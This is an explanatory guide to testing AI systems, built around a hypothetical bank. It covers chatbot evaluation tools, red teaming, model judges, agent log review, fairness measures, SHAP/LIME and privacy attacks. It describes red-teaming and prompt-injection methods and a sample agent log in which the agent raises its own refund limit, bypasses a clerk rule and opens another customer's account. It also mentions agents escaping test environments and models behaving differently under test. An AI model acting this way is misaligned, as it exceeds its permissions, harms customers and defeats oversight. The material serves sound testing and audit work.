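Free text is harder to score than a loan model's predictions, because a chatbot can phrase the right answer in many ways, and a wrong answer may differ from a right one by a single word. If a customer asks about an overdraft fee, "you pay €12" and "you pay twelve euros" mean the same thing, but "you don't pay €12" means the opposite.

Agents add another difficulty because they take actions as well as generate text. An agent that refunds a fee may pay the right amount to the right person but search through other customers' accounts first. A tester who checks only the refund will miss that search.

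### Why the supplier's tests are not enough

The supplier of a bank's language model tests it before release, but not on the bank's price list. When a customer asks the bank's chatbot about a fee, the chatbot searches the bank's documents and passes the most relevant passages to the model, which writes an answer from them. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. If the bank raises its overdraft fee from €10 to €12 but leaves the old price list among those documents, the search may return the old list, and even a perfect model will then answer €10.

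The software company Unique found something similar in its investment research assistant. According to Unique's *AI Verify Foundation*, about 200 realistic tests showed where the quality of the search determined the quality of the answers, and the company adjusted both the search and the model's instructions.

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore, recommends two levels of testing. Output testing treats the whole application as a black box and checks its replies. Component testing examines the parts, such as the search, the model's standing instructions, and the input and output filters. Testers can run a part alone, or remove it and see how the results change.

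Component testing is useful even when a chatbot's replies look good. The chatbot might find the wrong document and still give the right fee, perhaps because the old and new price lists agree on that item. The answer will be wrong once that price changes.

Good results for the model can also be out of date. IMDA warns that fine-tuning a model can weaken its safeguards. If the bank fine-tuned its model on old customer emails, the supplier's safety results would come from a version the bank no longer uses.

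### One question in Inspect

Each test in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source software, has three parts. The dataset holds the questions, usually with an expected answer for each. The solver produces a reply to each question, and the scorer grades the reply.

One item in the bank's dataset might be "went over my limit friday, paid it back monday, what will u charge me". The expected answer is €12, because the bank charges that amount in any month when a customer goes over the limit.

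The tester has to write a solver that calls the whole chatbot, so that the question passes through the filters and the document search. The simplest solver sends the question straight to a language model, which on its own has no information about the bank's fees. With the tester's solver, the chatbot replies that the customer will pay a fee of twelve euros.

A scorer that searches the reply for "€12" would mark it wrong. One that accepted both spellings would also accept the wrong answer "you won't have to pay the €12 fee". The tester therefore picks a scorer that sends the question, the expected answer and the reply to a second language model, called the model judge, which checks whether the two answers agree. The judge marks the reply correct. Inspect logs the reply, the mark and the judge's explanation, then calculates the share of correct replies after all items are finished.

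The parts are separate, so the bank can rerun the same questions with the same scorer after the supplier updates the model. An auditor who sees only the final percentage should ask which solver produced it, because putting the same questions to the model alone would measure something else.

### The five risks in Singapore's Starter Kit

Testers who use Inspect choose their own questions. The Starter Kit offers more guidance on what to ask and covers five risks. IMDA published it in January 2026 after consulting more than 60 companies.

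| Risk | How it could arise at the bank | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | The chatbot quotes an old fee or invents one | Questions with known answers; questions outside its subject |
| Bias in decision making | It recommends dearer accounts to some groups | Comparing groups; changing one personal detail |
| Undesirable content | It insults a customer or explains how to launder money | Malicious, borderline and harmless requests |
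| Data leakage | It reveals another customer's balance | Attempts to extract each type of sensitive data |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | An instruction hidden in a document makes it quote a false fee | Direct attacks; instructions hidden in material it reads |

The draft that IMDA released for comment in 2025 covered only four risks and did not include bias. The AI Verify Foundation's instructions for running the tests, *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, still list only those four, so a company that follows only these instructions will not test for bias.

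IMDA suggests splitting long answers into separate claims and calculating precision and completeness. Precision is the share of the application's claims that are correct. Completeness is the number of correct claims divided by the number of claims in the expected answer.

Suppose a customer asks about replacing a bank card. The expected answer has four claims: a new card costs €8, it is free if the old one was stolen, it arrives within five days, and the old card stops working at once. The chatbot answers that a new card costs €8 and arrives within two days, and that the old one stops working at once. Two of its three claims are right, so precision is 67%. It gives two of the four expected claims, so completeness is 50%. Because it leaves out that the replacement is free after a theft, a theft victim could pay €8 unnecessarily, even though the standard price it gave was correct.

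A tester without expected answers can measure grounding, also known as faithfulness, which is whether the source documents support each claim. This is convenient for a company whose policies change often, but a grounded answer can still be wrong if the source is out of date, as when a chatbot repeats the €10 price from the old price list.

### Running the tests in Moonshot

Project Moonshot is the AI Verify Foundation's free software for testing language models and the applications built on them. The tester selects an application, enters an access key and chooses a risk to test for. Moonshot can then run ready-made benchmarks.

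One of these, AILuminate from the industry group MLCommons, tests for undesirable content. Its public version has 100 prompts in each of 12 categories of harm, and Moonshot includes nine of the categories, or 900 prompts. A prompt might ask for help hiding stolen money. Moonshot sends each prompt to the bank's chatbot and passes the reply to LlamaGuard-2-8B, a model trained to recognise harmful content, which labels the reply acceptable or unacceptable. Moonshot then calculates the share of unacceptable replies, which it can also express as a grade.

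IMDA reports that this judge missed fewer unacceptable replies than the alternatives IMDA considered. Reducing such misses is a sensible priority for a safety test, though a stricter judge may also flag more replies that are harmless.

The chatbot could pass all 900 items by refusing every request, so the tester also needs legitimate requests that look suspicious, such as a customer asking how to "kill" a direct debit. XSTest, a public benchmark, has 250 safe prompts of this type and 200 unsafe ones. A chatbot that only discusses banking should refuse many of the safe prompts too, so the bank can't use XSTest results directly and would do better to write its own prompts.

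The same is true of most of the bank's tests. In January 2026, IMDA's benchmarks on general facts about Singapore and on Singapore's law were still in development, and a public benchmark would not include the bank's own fees.

### When a fixed list of questions is too short

A fixed list can only catch failures that somebody thought of or that happen often. The Starter Kit repeats a claim that about 10,000 prompts are enough to detect, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 replies. The correct figure is about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the tester has a 63% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

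Red teaming looks for rare failures more efficiently because each attempt builds on the last. People can do it by hand, or an attacking model can write a prompt, score the reply and try a better prompt until one works. The firm PRISM Eval tested Changi Airport's customer chatbot this way in six areas, including misinformation and illegal activities. Red teamers can also hold long conversations, which a list of single questions can't reproduce. One useful measure is the number of messages it takes to get an unsafe reply.

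Testers can attack an application more effectively if they know what it is for. CheckMate is a volunteer-run WhatsApp service that checks suspected scams, so criminals have a reason to make it declare their messages genuine. The testing firm Advai started with samples from public collections, including 300 from one and 100 from another. It then had people write 386 prompts specifically for CheckMate, using tricks such as doctored content and scam-like wording. According to IMDA, the tailored prompts were essential for finding weaknesses specific to the service.

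But the bank can't use red-teaming results to estimate how often the chatbot will fail with customers. If an expert breaks the chatbot in 40 of 100 attempts, that doesn't mean 40% of ordinary conversations will go wrong.

### How model judges work

People can grade a few hundred replies, but an automated test may produce tens of thousands, so some tests use a language model as the judge. The judge receives the question, the reply and written criteria, often with an expected answer or some graded examples. It returns a verdict, sometimes with an explanation. Some judges are general-purpose models. Others, like LlamaGuard, have extra training for one type of judgement, which makes them more consistent but less useful for anything else.

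The wording of the criteria can decide the result. The AI Verify Foundation points out that "faithful" may mean that the documents support a claim or merely that they don't contradict it. Suppose the chatbot says the bank refunds the overdraft fee to anyone who repays within a day, and the documents don't cover this. The reply fails under the first meaning and passes under the second. A bank that buys a ready-made faithfulness score should check which meaning the score uses.

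Model judges also have faults. IMDA lists inconsistent verdicts on repeated runs and a preference for longer answers. A judge may also share the application's blind spots if both run on the same or closely related models. In the AI Verify Foundation's report on its pilot, Leigh Bates of PwC names this risk but says PwC has not observed it so far. PwC sells testing tools built around model judges, so its account is not the best evidence. Using a judge from another supplier is a simple precaution.

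To check a judge, people who know the subject grade a sample of the same replies without seeing its results. Ideally, two people grade each reply. If they often disagree, the problem is probably unclear criteria rather than the judge. If they mostly agree, the tester examines the replies that the judge graded differently from the people, rewrites the criteria and repeats the check, preferably on a new sample.

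A judge's percentage of agreement with human graders can be very misleading when failures are rare. If 12 of 400 replies are wrong, a judge that approves all 400 agrees with the graders 97% of the time but catches none of the wrong ones. The tester needs to know how many of the wrong replies the judge caught and how many of the right ones it rejected.

### The bank's 400 questions

The bank takes 400 questions about fees from its customer emails, keeping the spelling mistakes, and has its staff write the expected answers. It counts a reply as wrong if any claim about a fee is false. The model judge marks 12 of the 400 replies wrong, or 3%, within the bank's 5% limit.

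The limit allows 20 wrong replies. If nine of the 388 replies the judge approved were also wrong, the true total would be 21, and the chatbot would fail. Staff should therefore read all 12 rejected replies and a random sample of the approved ones, and the bank should correct its estimate for any judging errors they find.

Suppose they also notice that 40 of the approved replies only gave the bank's phone number. That means the chatbot answered 360 questions and got 12 of them wrong, an error rate of 3.3%. That rate is hardly different from before, but one customer in ten got no answer. The second criterion, which sets how many questions the chatbot must answer, determines whether that is acceptable.

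The bank should next check what the 12 errors have in common. If ten of them concern joint accounts, one missing document may be the cause. The bank should also run the test more than once, since the same question can produce a different answer each time. IMDA recommends reporting the best and worst runs along with the average.

Even a confirmed 3% error rate is hard to interpret without a comparable baseline. The AI Verify Foundation's *Unique x QuantPi* (2025) reports that Unique and its tester had this problem with their scores in the pilot. The bank could get a baseline by putting the same questions to its call-centre staff. If they got 6% wrong, the chatbot would compare well.

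### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation wanted to find out how such testing works outside the laboratory. From February to May 2025, they matched 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that had built or used generative AI applications. Nine of the applications were in full use, seven had a limited group of users and one was still in testing. Twelve were for staff and five for the public. They included a hospital tool that summarises medical reports, an email writer for wealth managers at Standard Chartered and a tool that screens job candidates.

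The organisers required an outside firm to run technical tests on the whole application. Inaccuracy was the most common concern, followed by breaches of industry rules and unsafe content. According to the AI Verify Foundation, testers simulated unusual situations in ten of the 17 cases, used data specific to the application in nine, attacked the application in seven and ran standard benchmarks in five. Most testers used a few hundred test cases. They used models to grade replies in 13 or 14 of the 17 cases (the report's table and text differ), and people reviewed results about as often.

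Changi General Hospital's application, which reads a patient's reports and recommends when the next check-up should be, is a good argument for testing an application's parts separately. A general score for summary quality might give every fact the same weight, but a colonoscopy summary that omits the number of polyps could be useless. The testing firm, SoftServe, therefore compared the extracted facts with a correct version. It then used ordinary code to apply the medical guideline to those facts and compared the result with the application's recommendation. If the facts were right and the recommendation was wrong, the hospital would know that the error arose after the facts were extracted.

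The case that most resembles the bank's is FinMate, an assistant made by the software company Tookitaki for staff who investigate money laundering. It summarises cases and answers investigators' questions, according to Resaro (2025), the firm that tested it. The users are trusted employees, and Tookitaki and Resaro chose which risks to test with that in mind. The AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025) lists automated tests of precision, recall (completeness), faithfulness and misuse, which used database extracts and log files as well as FinMate's replies.

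Resaro checked whether the important amounts, dates, names and instructions appeared in FinMate's text and were correct. It also took 100 queries typical of normal use and damaged them, for example by altering missing values and adding numerical and logical errors.

It is hard to decide what counts as a good reply to a damaged query. Suppose a case contains three transfers of €9,500 and the tester changes one to €95,000 but leaves the stated total at €28,500. A summary that repeats all four figures is faithful to the record, but an investigator would prefer one that points out that the transfers don't add up to the total. The tester has to choose between these standards beforehand, or the model judge's scores will reflect one of them by accident.

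IMDA and the Foundation did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot provides good evidence about the difficulties of testing but almost none about how often the applications failed. In 13 of the 17 cases, participants struggled to find or create suitable test data. Five had problems with access to the application or its speed, five with confidentiality, four with tracing what happened inside the application, four with getting enough time from experts, and three with repeating their results. The AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Management Institution x LatticeFlow AI* (2025), about a tool for advisers to wealthy clients, mentions problems with both access and repeating results.

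Ten testers used their own private platforms, and some did not want to publish much about their methods, which makes their work hard for others to repeat. The pilot also aimed to lay the foundations of a market for outside testing, and nearly half the participants sell such tests, so their enthusiasm for outside testers is weak evidence that a company like the bank needs one. The estimate of effort is more useful. Many of the tests took the two sides 50 to 100 hours in total, which is a small effort for a bank whose chatbot answers 10,000 fee questions a month.

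### Required pass rates in China

IMDA sets no universal pass mark, reasoning that a medical application needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry service. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default target of 95% safe replies, but each agency can change the target.

China's approach is much more prescriptive. In February 2024, the country's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Human reviewers must find at least 90% of the replies acceptable in a random sample of 1,000 or more. The document also requires at least 500 questions that the service should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The service must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should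 refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, so a chatbot can't pass by refusing everything. A national standard with the same name took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but regulators assess most public chatbots before launch, so companies have good reason to follow it.

Fixed thresholds make companies easier to compare and leave less room to choose lenient ones. But their usefulness depends on which risks are listed. The Chinese list starts with political content, including threats to state power and the socialist system. A bank's chatbot could meet every threshold and still misquote the bank's fees.

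Japan's approach is closer to Singapore's. Its AI Safety Institute has published a voluntary guide with ten points to evaluate, including toxic output, misinformation, privacy and robustness. It has also published a free tool for running evaluations based on the guide.

### What changes when the system can act

Only three of the 17 applications in the pilot used a language model to direct an agent's work. In July 2025, IMDA opened a permanent successor to the pilot. Techgoondu's *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents prompt injections* (2025) reports that the successor added agents to the systems being tested. On 14 October 2026, IMDA released a separate Starter Kit for agents.

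*Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes two incidents caused by agents. In Australia, an agent whose user wanted a place in a gym class found a weakness in the booking system and removed somebody else from the waiting list. Another agent, made by Meta, gave a buyer the home address of a person selling something online and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. Both agents were making progress with their tasks, so a test that measured only progress would have counted these actions in their favour.

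Long tasks give an agent more chances to make mistakes. If it gets each step right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, it will complete a ten-step task without a mistake only 82% of the time. The agent may correct some of its mistakes, or an early one may spoil everything that follows, and the tester can't tell from the final result which happened.

The new kit therefore directs testers to the agent's log, which records what it did at each step. Suppose the bank lets its chatbot refund fees of up to €10 and sends larger refunds to a clerk. A customer complains of being charged the €12 overdraft fee twice, and the chatbot refunds €12. The amount is right, but the log might contain the following. The left-hand column lists what Chee says the kit examines.

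| What the tester examines | What the bank's log contains |
|---|---|
| Tools the agent used | Account search, price list, refund system, settings page |
| Information it accessed | The customer's account and that of a neighbour with the same surname |
| Decisions along the way | It correctly identified the second charge as a duplicate |
| Erroneous or unauthorised actions | It raised its own refund limit to €20 |
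| Permissions and boundaries | It ignored the rule that a clerk handles refunds above €10 |
| Safeguards | No alert when the limit changed |

The customer would be satisfied, and a test of the outcome alone would record a success.

AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) sets out the kit's four steps, which the bank could apply to its refunds as follows.

1. **Identify the risks.** The bank lists what the agent can reach and change. An agent that can only read the price list needs far less testing than one that can move money.
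2. **Design the tests.** The bank builds a copy of its systems with invented customers, since a test on real accounts could pay out real money. Some of the tasks should be ones that the agent ought not to finish, like the €12 refund. An agent that can always succeed within the rules never has a reason to break them.
3. **Analyse the results and logs.** The tester records whether the refund was right and, separately, whether each step was allowed.
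4. **Monitor and retest.** The bank watches for the same warning signs once real customers use the agent, and repeats the tests when something changes.

The copy of the bank's systems needs its own secure boundaries, or the agent may escape the test environment, as OpenAI's agents did before they hacked Hugging Face.

Inspect can also run this kind of test, with the agent as the solver. The agent has its tools and a closed environment to work in, and the scorer can examine the state of that environment afterwards. In the refund example, ordinary code could check that the right account received €12 and that the refund limit was still €10. This takes less computing and is more reliable than having a model judge read the whole log. A model judge is more useful for questions that simple rules can't settle, such as whether the agent had a good reason to open the neighbour's account.

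A log is only useful if it is complete. Four of the pilot's cases lacked detailed records of what happened inside the application, and most of those applications did far less than an agent does. If the bank's software records each refund but not each search, the log will not show the visit to the neighbour's account. The bank should decide what to record before it gives the agent access to anything. Even a complete log shows only how the agent behaved during the test, and some models act differently when they recognise a test.

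## Testing fairness, explanations and privacy

A bank's loan model can be accurate and still approve one group of applicants much more often than another, come with misleading explanations of its decisions, or reveal details of past borrowers. Each problem needs its own test. Before testing fairness, the bank also has to choose a definition of it, because the common definitions give different answers.

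### The measures AI Verify offers

Most fairness measures start from four counts. For the loan model, a positive prediction is a prediction that the applicant will repay, and the bank approves everyone who gets one.

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Refused | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

The tester fills in this table for each group, turns the counts into rates and compares them. AI Verify Foundation's *Fairness Metrics Toolbox for Classification* lists ten measures that the software reports. Two of them need only the approval rate, which is (TP + FP) divided by all applicants in the group:

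Demographic parity gap = approval rate of group A − approval rate of group B

Disparate impact ratio = lower approval rate ÷ higher approval rate

AI Verify's name for the gap is "equal selection parity". The other eight measures compare how often the model is right or wrong about each group, and four of them are enough to explain the rest:

- True positive rate = TP ÷ (TP + FN), the share of good payers the bank approves
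- False positive rate = FP ÷ (FP + TN), the share of defaulters it approves
- Positive predictive value = TP ÷ (TP + FP), the share of approved applicants who repay
- Negative predictive value = TN ÷ (TN + FN), the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted

The remaining four are these same rates subtracted from 1. A bank that approves 90% of good payers refuses 10% of them, so a 3-point gap between two groups in one rate is always a 3-point gap in the other. These four measures therefore add no evidence to a report that shows all ten. "Equal error rates" usually means that every group has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate.

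The AI Verify Foundation's guide to choosing a measure mistakenly swaps the definitions of the false negative rate and the false positive rate, contradicting its own table of terms. A bank that relied on those definitions would confuse good payers it refused with defaulters it approved. The guide also wrongly defines the two approval measures by the number of approvals instead of the share. If 300 men and 100 women apply and the bank approves 60% of each, it approves 180 men and 60 women. The ratio of women's approvals to men's is 0.33, which looks like severe discrimination although the approval rates are identical.

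### How the decision tree chooses

To help companies pick from the list, the Foundation adapted a decision tree from Aequitas, an older open-source toolkit for bias audits. The tree has three questions:

1. Does fairness here mean equal representation, correct predictions or wrong predictions?
2. Whose treatment matters most, for example qualified people who get the opportunity or unqualified people who get it?
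3. Does the final decision depend heavily on the model?

The answer to the last question determines whether the measure divides by actual outcomes or by the model's predictions. In the Foundation's example, a model predicts who will get a job. The user cares about correct predictions and about qualified candidates receiving offers, and a person makes the final decision. These answers lead to the tree's recommendation to compare true positive rates.

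Suppose the bank gives the same first two answers, but its loan system decides without a clerk. The guide's reasoning implies that the measure should now divide by predictions, which presumably leads to positive predictive value. That would be odd for a bank worried about refusing good payers, because positive predictive value leaves out everyone the bank refused. The guide doesn't explain why a clerk's involvement should change which applicants count.

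The tree is still useful because it makes the company write down which harm it wants to avoid. Amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook* also uses a fairness tree, but starts by listing which groups a system might harm and how. This is a sensible addition, because even the best measure doesn't help if the tester compares the wrong groups.

### Why the measures conflict

According to the AI Verify Foundation, researchers have proposed more than 20 fairness measures, and no system can satisfy them all. The measures conflict when groups repay loans at different rates.

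Suppose 100 employees and 100 self-employed people apply for loans, and 80 of the employees and 60 of the self-employed would repay. The bank approves 76 employees, 72 of whom repay. It can then set the cut-off score for the self-employed in three ways, each of which makes one measure equal for both groups.

| | Employees | Self-employed: equal error rates | Self-employed: equal approval | Self-employed: equal predictive value |
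|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 76% | 62% | 76% | 38% |
| Good payers approved | 90% | 90% | 97% | 60% |
| Defaulters approved | 20% | 20% | 45% | 5% |
| Approved applicants who repay | 95% | 87% | 76% | 95% |

If the bank's error rates are the same for both groups, it approves fewer self-employed people than employees, and the self-employed people it approves default more often. If it approves both groups at the same rate, it lends to 18 self-employed people who default, compared with 4 employees who do. For approved applicants in both groups to repay equally often, the bank has to refuse 24 of the 60 self-employed people who would have repaid.

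A better model would not remove the conflict. When error rates are equal, the gap in approval is

(difference in repayment rates) × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Here that is 0.20 × (0.90 − 0.20), or 14 points. The gap disappears only if both groups repay equally often, or if the model approves defaulters as often as good payers, which would make it useless. A perfect model would have the largest gap, 20 points, but it would satisfy all the error measures because it would make no errors. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published proofs in 2016 that several of the error measures also conflict with one another when a model is imperfect.

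The repayment rates may partly result from unfair treatment. If the self-employed default more often because the bank charges them higher interest, equal error rates would carry that disadvantage into new decisions.

### The bank's 7-point gap

The bank runs its loan system on 400 applicants, 200 men and 200 women. It approves 124 men (62%) and 110 women (55%). The demographic parity gap is 7 percentage points, and the disparate impact ratio is 0.55 ÷ 0.62, or 0.89.

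The bank had set a tolerance of 5 points, so the system fails. It would pass the "four-fifths rule", which US agencies adopted in 1978 as a rule of thumb for decisions about jobs. Under this rule, investigators generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of possible discrimination. With 62% of men approved, the bank could approve as few as 100 of the 200 women and still pass, with a gap of 12 points.

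Which figure is stricter depends on the approval rates. If the bank approved 2% of men and 1% of women, the gap would be only 1 point but the ratio would be 0.5. Approval rates of 95% and 85% give a ratio of 0.89 again, although the bank would be refusing women three times as often as men. Publishing both approval rates and the number of applicants lets readers calculate whichever comparison they need. The number of applicants matters because, with only 400, part of the 7-point gap could be due to chance.

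An approval gap does not show whether the bank refused women who would have repaid. The true positive rate would show this, but the bank can calculate it only from past loans, which leave out everyone it refused. Equal rates among past borrowers would therefore not show whether the bank's earlier methods turned away people who would have repaid.

AI Verify's framework also includes a counterfactual fairness assessment, which checks individual cases. In a simple version, a bank changes "woman" to "man" on an application and sees whether the decision changes. If the model doesn't use gender, the decision won't change, even if the model relies on part-time work or career breaks, which are more common among women.

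### Whether to fix one measure

AI Verify lets the system's owner choose the fairness measure, as well as the limits for other tests. The best argument for this freedom is that the worst mistake depends on the use. A hospital that screens for cancer should worry most about missing sick patients, and it would have no reason to aim for equal rates of positive results across groups if one group has the disease more often. A company that advertises training courses may care more about reaching everyone equally. The freedom also lets owners consult the people affected about how to define fairness, which the AI Verify Foundation recommends where feasible.

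A company can calculate every measure and then choose the one that looks best. The bank could describe any of the three cut-offs in the table above as fair. Two banks could also report success on different measures, so customers and supervisors couldn't compare them. A fixed measure prevents this, and New York City's law on hiring software prescribes one.

But companies may then aim to meet the number rather than to treat people fairly. The bank could meet its 5-point tolerance by approving four more women or by refusing four more men. Either change would improve the test result equally, but refusing more men wouldn't help any women. People can also start using a fixed measure for purposes it doesn't suit, as they did with the four-fifths rule.

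A reasonable compromise is for the regulator to set what companies must report and for each company to justify its choice of acceptance criterion. For loans, the report could give each group's approval rate, true positive rate and positive predictive value, along with the numbers of people and a warning about missing outcomes. This would take little extra work, since the software already calculates these figures, and it would make a flattering choice of criterion easy to spot. A banking supervisor could reasonably set the criterion too, because the loan systems it oversees are fairly similar, unlike the systems that a general-purpose toolkit such as AI Verify has to cover.

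### How SHAP and LIME score inputs

A customer who is refused a loan may want to know why, and an auditor may want to know whether the model relies on gender. Feature-attribution methods are meant to answer both questions by giving each input a score for how much it contributed to a result. The two best-known methods are SHAP and LIME.

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose the average applicant scores 70 out of 100, and an applicant with low income and high debts scores 45. SHAP assigns part of the 25-point difference to income and the rest to debts.

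| Inputs fixed at this applicant's values | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 70 |
| Income only | 60 |
| Debts only | 65 |
| Both | 45 |

If the program adds income first, income accounts for 10 points and debts for the next 15. If it adds debts first, debts account for 5 and income for 20. SHAP averages the two orders and assigns −15 to income and −10 to debts, which together make up the full 25 points. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations, so the software usually estimates the scores from a sample of them or uses a shortcut for a particular type of model.

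LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of the application and records the model's answer to each. It then fits a simple formula to those answers, with copies closer to the original counting more. The weights in the formula become the scores. For example, a weight of 3 per €1,000 of income means that, for applicants like this one, each extra €1,000 adds about 3 points.

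### Where explanations mislead

SHAP's results depend on how the program fills in the inputs that it hasn't fixed. Suppose the application form records both yearly and monthly income, but the model uses only the yearly figure, and a low income reduces an applicant's score by 20 points. One version of SHAP fills in each missing field independently and assigns all 20 points to yearly income. Another version fills in only values that fit the fields already fixed. Since monthly income reveals yearly income, this version assigns 10 points to each, even though the model never uses monthly income.

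The same thing can happen with gender, so an auditor could conclude from one version that the model uses it and from the other that it doesn't. The independent version correctly shows which inputs the model uses, but it has to test the model on impossible applicants, such as someone who earns €60,000 a year and €1,000 a month.

In 2020 Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues showed how a dishonest developer could exploit such artificial inputs. They built models that made decisions about real people based only on race or gender, but switched to a harmless rule when an input looked artificial. LIME and SHAP largely tested the harmless rule, so they often ranked a harmless field, rather than race or gender, as the most important. The method worked better against LIME than against SHAP.

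Explanations can also be unreliable when nobody is cheating. Satyapriya Krishna, Tessa Han and colleagues compared popular explanation methods in 2022 and found that they often disagreed about which inputs mattered most. The data scientists they interviewed had no principled way to settle these disagreements, so a company could choose the explanation it prefers.

Even a correct score is easy to misread. The customer can't work out from a score of −15 for income how much more they would need to earn to get the loan. Men and women may also have unequal chances when the score for gender is zero, because other inputs may be closely linked to gender.

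The simplest way for the bank to avoid this problem is to use a loan model that is easy to explain, such as a logistic regression. Each input has a fixed weight, so anyone with the formula can calculate exactly how much that input moved the score. The AI Verify Foundation encourages companies to prefer models that are easy to explain and to record their reasons if they choose a less explainable one.

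### The review of government toolkits

Despite these problems, several governments have recommended such methods. In *Risky Analysis*, a report for the non-profit research group World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon (2023) examined AI governance tools from governments and international bodies. They found that more than 38% of these tools mentioned, recommended or included at least one of three problematic measures: the four-fifths rule, SHAP and LIME. VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds* puts the total at 18 tools, so seven had this fault. At least 12 entries in the OECD's much larger catalogue of tools had it too.

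The objection to the four-fifths rule is that toolmakers turned a rough guide for US employers into a general formula for fairness. A lender in Singapore or France may then test its system against a figure that has no standing in local law and was not designed for loans.

The label "faulty fixes", which spread in the press, is too strong for what Kaye and Dixon counted. They counted a guide that merely mentions SHAP the same as software that runs it by default. With only 18 tools in the review, reclassifying one would change the result by almost 6 percentage points. The finding is still a good reason to check a government tool's methods before relying on them, especially as Kaye and Dixon found no consistent system of quality control for such tools.

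There is little evidence that the tools have improved since 2023. The World Privacy Forum's *AI governance tools* page reports that Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment has evolved, but that tool is a questionnaire, so changes to it are weak evidence about the three measures. AI Verify's current framework still includes disparate impact among the measures a company can choose. This is defensible if the company also reports the approval rates and doesn't treat a ratio of 0.8 as proof of fairness.

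### Testing whether a model reveals its training data

A model can also harm people whose data it was trained on. CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for testers by France's data protection authority, describes the main ways of extracting such data. The simplest is membership inference, an attempt to determine whether a person's record was in the training data. A person's presence in the data can itself be sensitive if the data came from a dating app or a psychiatric hospital.

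The method works because a model may behave differently on records it was trained on. For instance, it may be 99.8% confident about a training record and less confident about a similar new one. To test its loan model, the bank could take 500 loans from the training data and 500 from outside it. An attacker guesses that a loan was in the training data whenever the model's confidence is above a chosen level.

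| Confidence level | Training loans flagged | Other loans flagged | Correct guesses overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 300 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 60% |
| Above 99.9% | 25 of 500 | 1 of 500 | 52% |

At the higher level, the attacker is right about only 52% of the loans, hardly better than guessing at random. But 25 of the 26 loans the attacker flags are in the training data, so those 25 borrowers have almost no protection. A privacy report that gives only the overall percentage would not show this. In practice the attacker would be less certain, because far fewer than half of the people they might check are in the bank's training data.

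A more thorough tester trains several imitations of the model, called shadow models, and includes a given record in the training data of only some of them. The tester then trains another program to recognise the resulting difference in behaviour and applies it to the real model. This requires more computing power, as well as suitable data.

Other attacks go beyond membership and recover details about a person. In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a person's record and tries different values for the rest. If the model is much more confident when the income is €80,000 than when it is €20,000, the higher figure is probably the true one. In a reconstruction attack on a face-recognition model, the attacker starts with random pixels and repeatedly adjusts them to raise the model's score for a particular person. The result is often a blurred but recognisable face.

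The bank's chatbot is probably a greater risk than its loan model. A logistic regression with 20 inputs has 21 adjustable numbers, far too few to memorise 40,000 loans. A language model has billions, and an attacker can ask it for text. Lausson (2026) recalls in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* that people once got ChatGPT to reproduce training data by making it repeat the word "poem". If the bank fine-tuned its chatbot on customer emails, it should test whether the chatbot completes an email when given the opening words.

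### PANAME

Researchers have studied these attacks for about a decade, but companies have found the research hard to use. CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) launch notice lists the obstacles: the literature is scattered, research code needs a lot of work before a company can run it, and there is no common way to program the tests. In June 2025, CNIL and three partners began an 18-month project to build a shared tool, PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models). CNIL runs the project and handles the legal side. PEReN does most of the programming, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI contributes its knowledge of attacks, and a research project led by Inria provides scientific direction.

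The partners announced the first version on schedule on 7 December 2026, and CNIL put it online the next day. According to *PANAME* (Aubard, 2026), the software is open source and every audit has the same five steps. The bank would connect PANAME to its model, load the test data, run an extraction method, calculate the risk and generate a report. PANAME can already connect to models with an OpenAI-style interface, language models in the common GGUF file format, and some classifiers. The bank could write its own connection for other kinds of model.

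About 30 companies tried PANAME before its release, and CNIL calls their feedback very positive. CNIL leads the project, so this is weak evidence that the tool works well. A better test would be to make a model memorise certain records and measure how many of them PANAME finds. The partners plan a workshop in early 2027 and a scientific challenge, which has no date yet.

The results could have legal consequences, because data protection law doesn't apply to a model that is truly anonymous. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, decided that developers can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous, and will very often have to show that it resists extraction. Under CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), the model's status depends on whether someone could extract personal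 data from it by means they are reasonably likely to use.

A PANAME report can therefore support a company's claim that its model is anonymous, but CNIL warns that a test that finds no leak can't definitively rule one out. A report that finds a leak is much stronger evidence, because anyone with the same access can repeat the attack and compare the output with the original records.

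## Sample sizes, error margins and pass marks

The bank tested its loan model on 1,000 past loans and its chatbot on 400 questions, but it wants to know how they will do on other loans and questions. A different sample would have given a slightly different score. Statisticians express this uncertainty as an interval around the result.

### The 95% interval

If many testers each drew their own sample and calculated a 95% interval from it, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate, meaning the rate over all cases of the same kind. For a proportion *p* in a sample of *n*, the textbook formula is

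p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

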